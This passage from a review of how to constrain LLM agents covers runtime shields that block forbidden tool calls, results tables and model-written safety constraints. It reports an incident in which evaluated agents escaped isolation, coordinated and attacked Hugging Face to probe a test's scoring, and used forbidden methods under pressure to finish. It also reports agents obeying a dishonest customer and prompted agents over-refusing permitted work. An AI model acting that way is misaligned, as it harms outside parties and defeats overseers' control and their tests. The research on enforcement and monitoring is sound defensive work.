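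The benchmark has no version without the constraints, so it can't measure how much the constraints reduced violations. No human checked the ratings from the four language-model judges, although at least three of them agreed on 96.5% of runs. Nearly half of the scenarios concern health care and clinical trials. Li and colleagues describe the set as a stress test, not an estimate of failure rates in real use.

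### The July 2026 incident

Both benchmarks ran in closed test environments, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It judged that their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Lee and colleagues summarise OpenAI's own technical report, also published that month, as saying that the agents had been trained to persist, rarely gave up, and turned increasingly to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve. The incident shows that pressure to finish can contribute to harm outside a test environment, and that a task with no permitted solution is dangerous if the agent has no acceptable way to stop.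 It doesn't show that a goal-only instruction caused the attack, because the training, the impossible tasks and the failed isolation all played a part, and there was no comparison group with a clearer rule or less persistence.

### Enforcing a rule on tool calls

A designer who can't rely on the agent to follow a written rule can check each tool call before it takes effect. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts shields to do this for language-model agents. Its running example is a business travel manual. An employee must check the distance before any booking, may not fly less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available.

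The first rule, for a given route, becomes

¬booked W checked,

where W is the weak until. An agent that never checks and never books also satisfies this formula, so the specification needs a second part, F booked, which requires a successful booking before the agent finishes.

A program builds a game from these formulas, like the one behind the water tank's shield, in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses their results. At each point in the game, the program marks the unsafe calls and, unlike the tank's shield, also marks the calls that make progress. A run for a request to travel from Toronto to Chicago might go as follows.

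1. The agent tries to book a train. The shield blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance.
2. The agent tries to book a flight, and the shield blocks that too.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km. Both kinds of booking are now allowed.
4. The agent tries to book business class. The order of calls is correct, but nobody has given an urgent reason, so a separate check of the call's details blocks it and proposes economy class.
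5. The agent books an economy seat. Only now may it declare the task finished.

The shield's suggestions matter because an agent told only that a call is forbidden may repeat it until its time runs out, as Anand and colleagues observed with other guards. If the designer has access to the model's next-token probabilities, the shield can also set the probability of tokens that lead only to forbidden calls to zero and raise the probability of tokens that lead to useful ones.

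Refusing to let the agent finish is risky when no permitted booking exists, because the agent can't complete the duty, and can't declare the task finished until it reaches a preset limit on calls. For tasks like those of Lee and colleagues, the specification would have to list "stop and report" as an acceptable ending. Otherwise the shield would create the same pressure to continue that increased violations in those tasks, although it would still block every forbidden call it recognised.

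*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call. In the paper's example, a shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. Agent-C keeps a record of past calls and uses a logic solver to test whether the new call could belong to a compliant run. If not, it has the model generate a different call. If it finds no compliant call after a set number of attempts, it issues an error message, which does not change the shop's data. Agent-C can also consult that data, for instance to check that the order belongs to the customer whose identity was confirmed.

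The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compiles each rule into an automaton, much as a planner does. One rule requires approval before a refund and limits the refund to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes $50, the automaton detects a permanent violation and the system blocks the call. For a liveness rule such as "send a confirmation after each refund", the system keeps the duty on a list, reminds the agent before the session ends, and counts a violation only if the agent never sends the confirmation.

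### Effects on violations and task success

Enforcement reduced violations in all three studies, and task success usually rose or stayed about the same.

| Test | Measure | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues, shop, Qwen3-32B | Runs that comply | 37.7% | 100% |
| | Runs that comply and succeed | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues, shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs that comply | 93.0% | 100% |
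| | Runs that comply and succeed | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues, seven services, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden tasks blocked | 32% | 98% |
| | Permitted tasks completed | 91% | 90% |
| Anand and colleagues, shop, GPT-5.4 mini | Tasks passed in all five runs | 21% | 40% |

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call their system lets through satisfies the formal specification, so 100% compliance with that specification is expected. Their success measure counts a run that completes the task but breaks the policy as a failure, so success can rise simply because some of those runs now comply. Enforcement increased the number of tasks completed within the policy, but the figures don't show whether it increased the total number completed.

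In 17 further tasks, a dishonest customer tries to get something forbidden from the shop, such as a refund to the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in about 29% of runs when the policy was only in its prompt, and in none when the policy was enforced. The enforcement checks made ordinary tasks about 44% slower for Qwen3-32B.

Xiao and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for a designer choosing between writing a rule in the prompt and enforcing it. With the rules in the prompt, the agent left 94% of the forbidden tasks undone, almost as many as with enforcement. But it completed only 64% of the permitted tasks, because it also refused actions the rules allowed. Having a second language model judge each call stopped 98% of the forbidden tasks, but the agent then completed only 24% of the permitted ones. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted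 agent's success on permitted tasks fell to 18%, while with enforcement it stayed at 77% or above.

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt prevented only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while enforcement still prevented 98%. The automaton does the same check whichever model proposes the call. (Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and their implementation started from that company's software, so an independent replication would be valuable.)

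The same automata can score finished runs, which shows how much an outcome-only test misses. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench checks only whether the final database is correct, so it is a goal-only specification. Of the Claude 3.7 runs that passed, 97% to 99% had broken the written policy's rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Most of these violations were probably harmless, but the benchmark would have given the same score to a run that skipped an identity check.

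Anand and colleagues report less success. Even with the shield, GPT-5.4 mini passed only 40% of the shop tasks in all five runs. Their system relies more on interpretation by language models. One translates the manual into formulas beforehand, and another turns requests and free-text results into labels during the run. A separate model tests the translation on example runs, which can expose errors but can't prove that the formulas match the manual. Compliance dropped when they used weaker models for the translation.

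All three systems check only tool calls, so they can't stop an agent from giving a customer false information in a message. Like any shield, they also miss hazards that nobody has listed.

### Constraints that the model writes itself

In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap by having the model propose the missing rules. Before the task starts, the method prompts the model to think like a safety expert and list three to five specific constraints, such as "do not delete protected files". It adds these to the user's goal. At each step, it generates several candidate actions, combines the best ones, alters the worst and has another model, GPT-4o, choose the one that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the agent stops.

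The method was tested in a simulated environment with tools, where unsafe actions could leak private data or lose money. It reduced the share of tasks with unsafe behaviour from 21.5% to 4.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 33.1% to 6.3% for Llama 3.1 405B. Helpfulness ratings rose slightly for both models. For GPT-4 the share fell from 22.2%, but the paper reports the final value as 7.0% in its main comparison and 0.7% in a later one. Both are reductions, so the method probably helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

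In a second test, an agent repeatedly rewrote posts to attract more attention. The posts became more toxic over time in 76% of cases with plain GPT-4, and in 37% with the added constraints and selection. Nobody had told the agent that toxicity mattered, so toxicity was an omitted variable that the goal pushed in a harmful direction.

With three candidates per step, the method needed about 24 model calls per task, compared with about five for a simple check. The models are also old. Language models both chose the actions and judged whether they were safe, so a hazard that all of them fail to detect would affect neither the choice nor the score. A model may have learned that glass breaks, which gives it an advantage over a planner whose state doesn't include the display case, but this only helps if the model takes the glass into account before the robot sets off.
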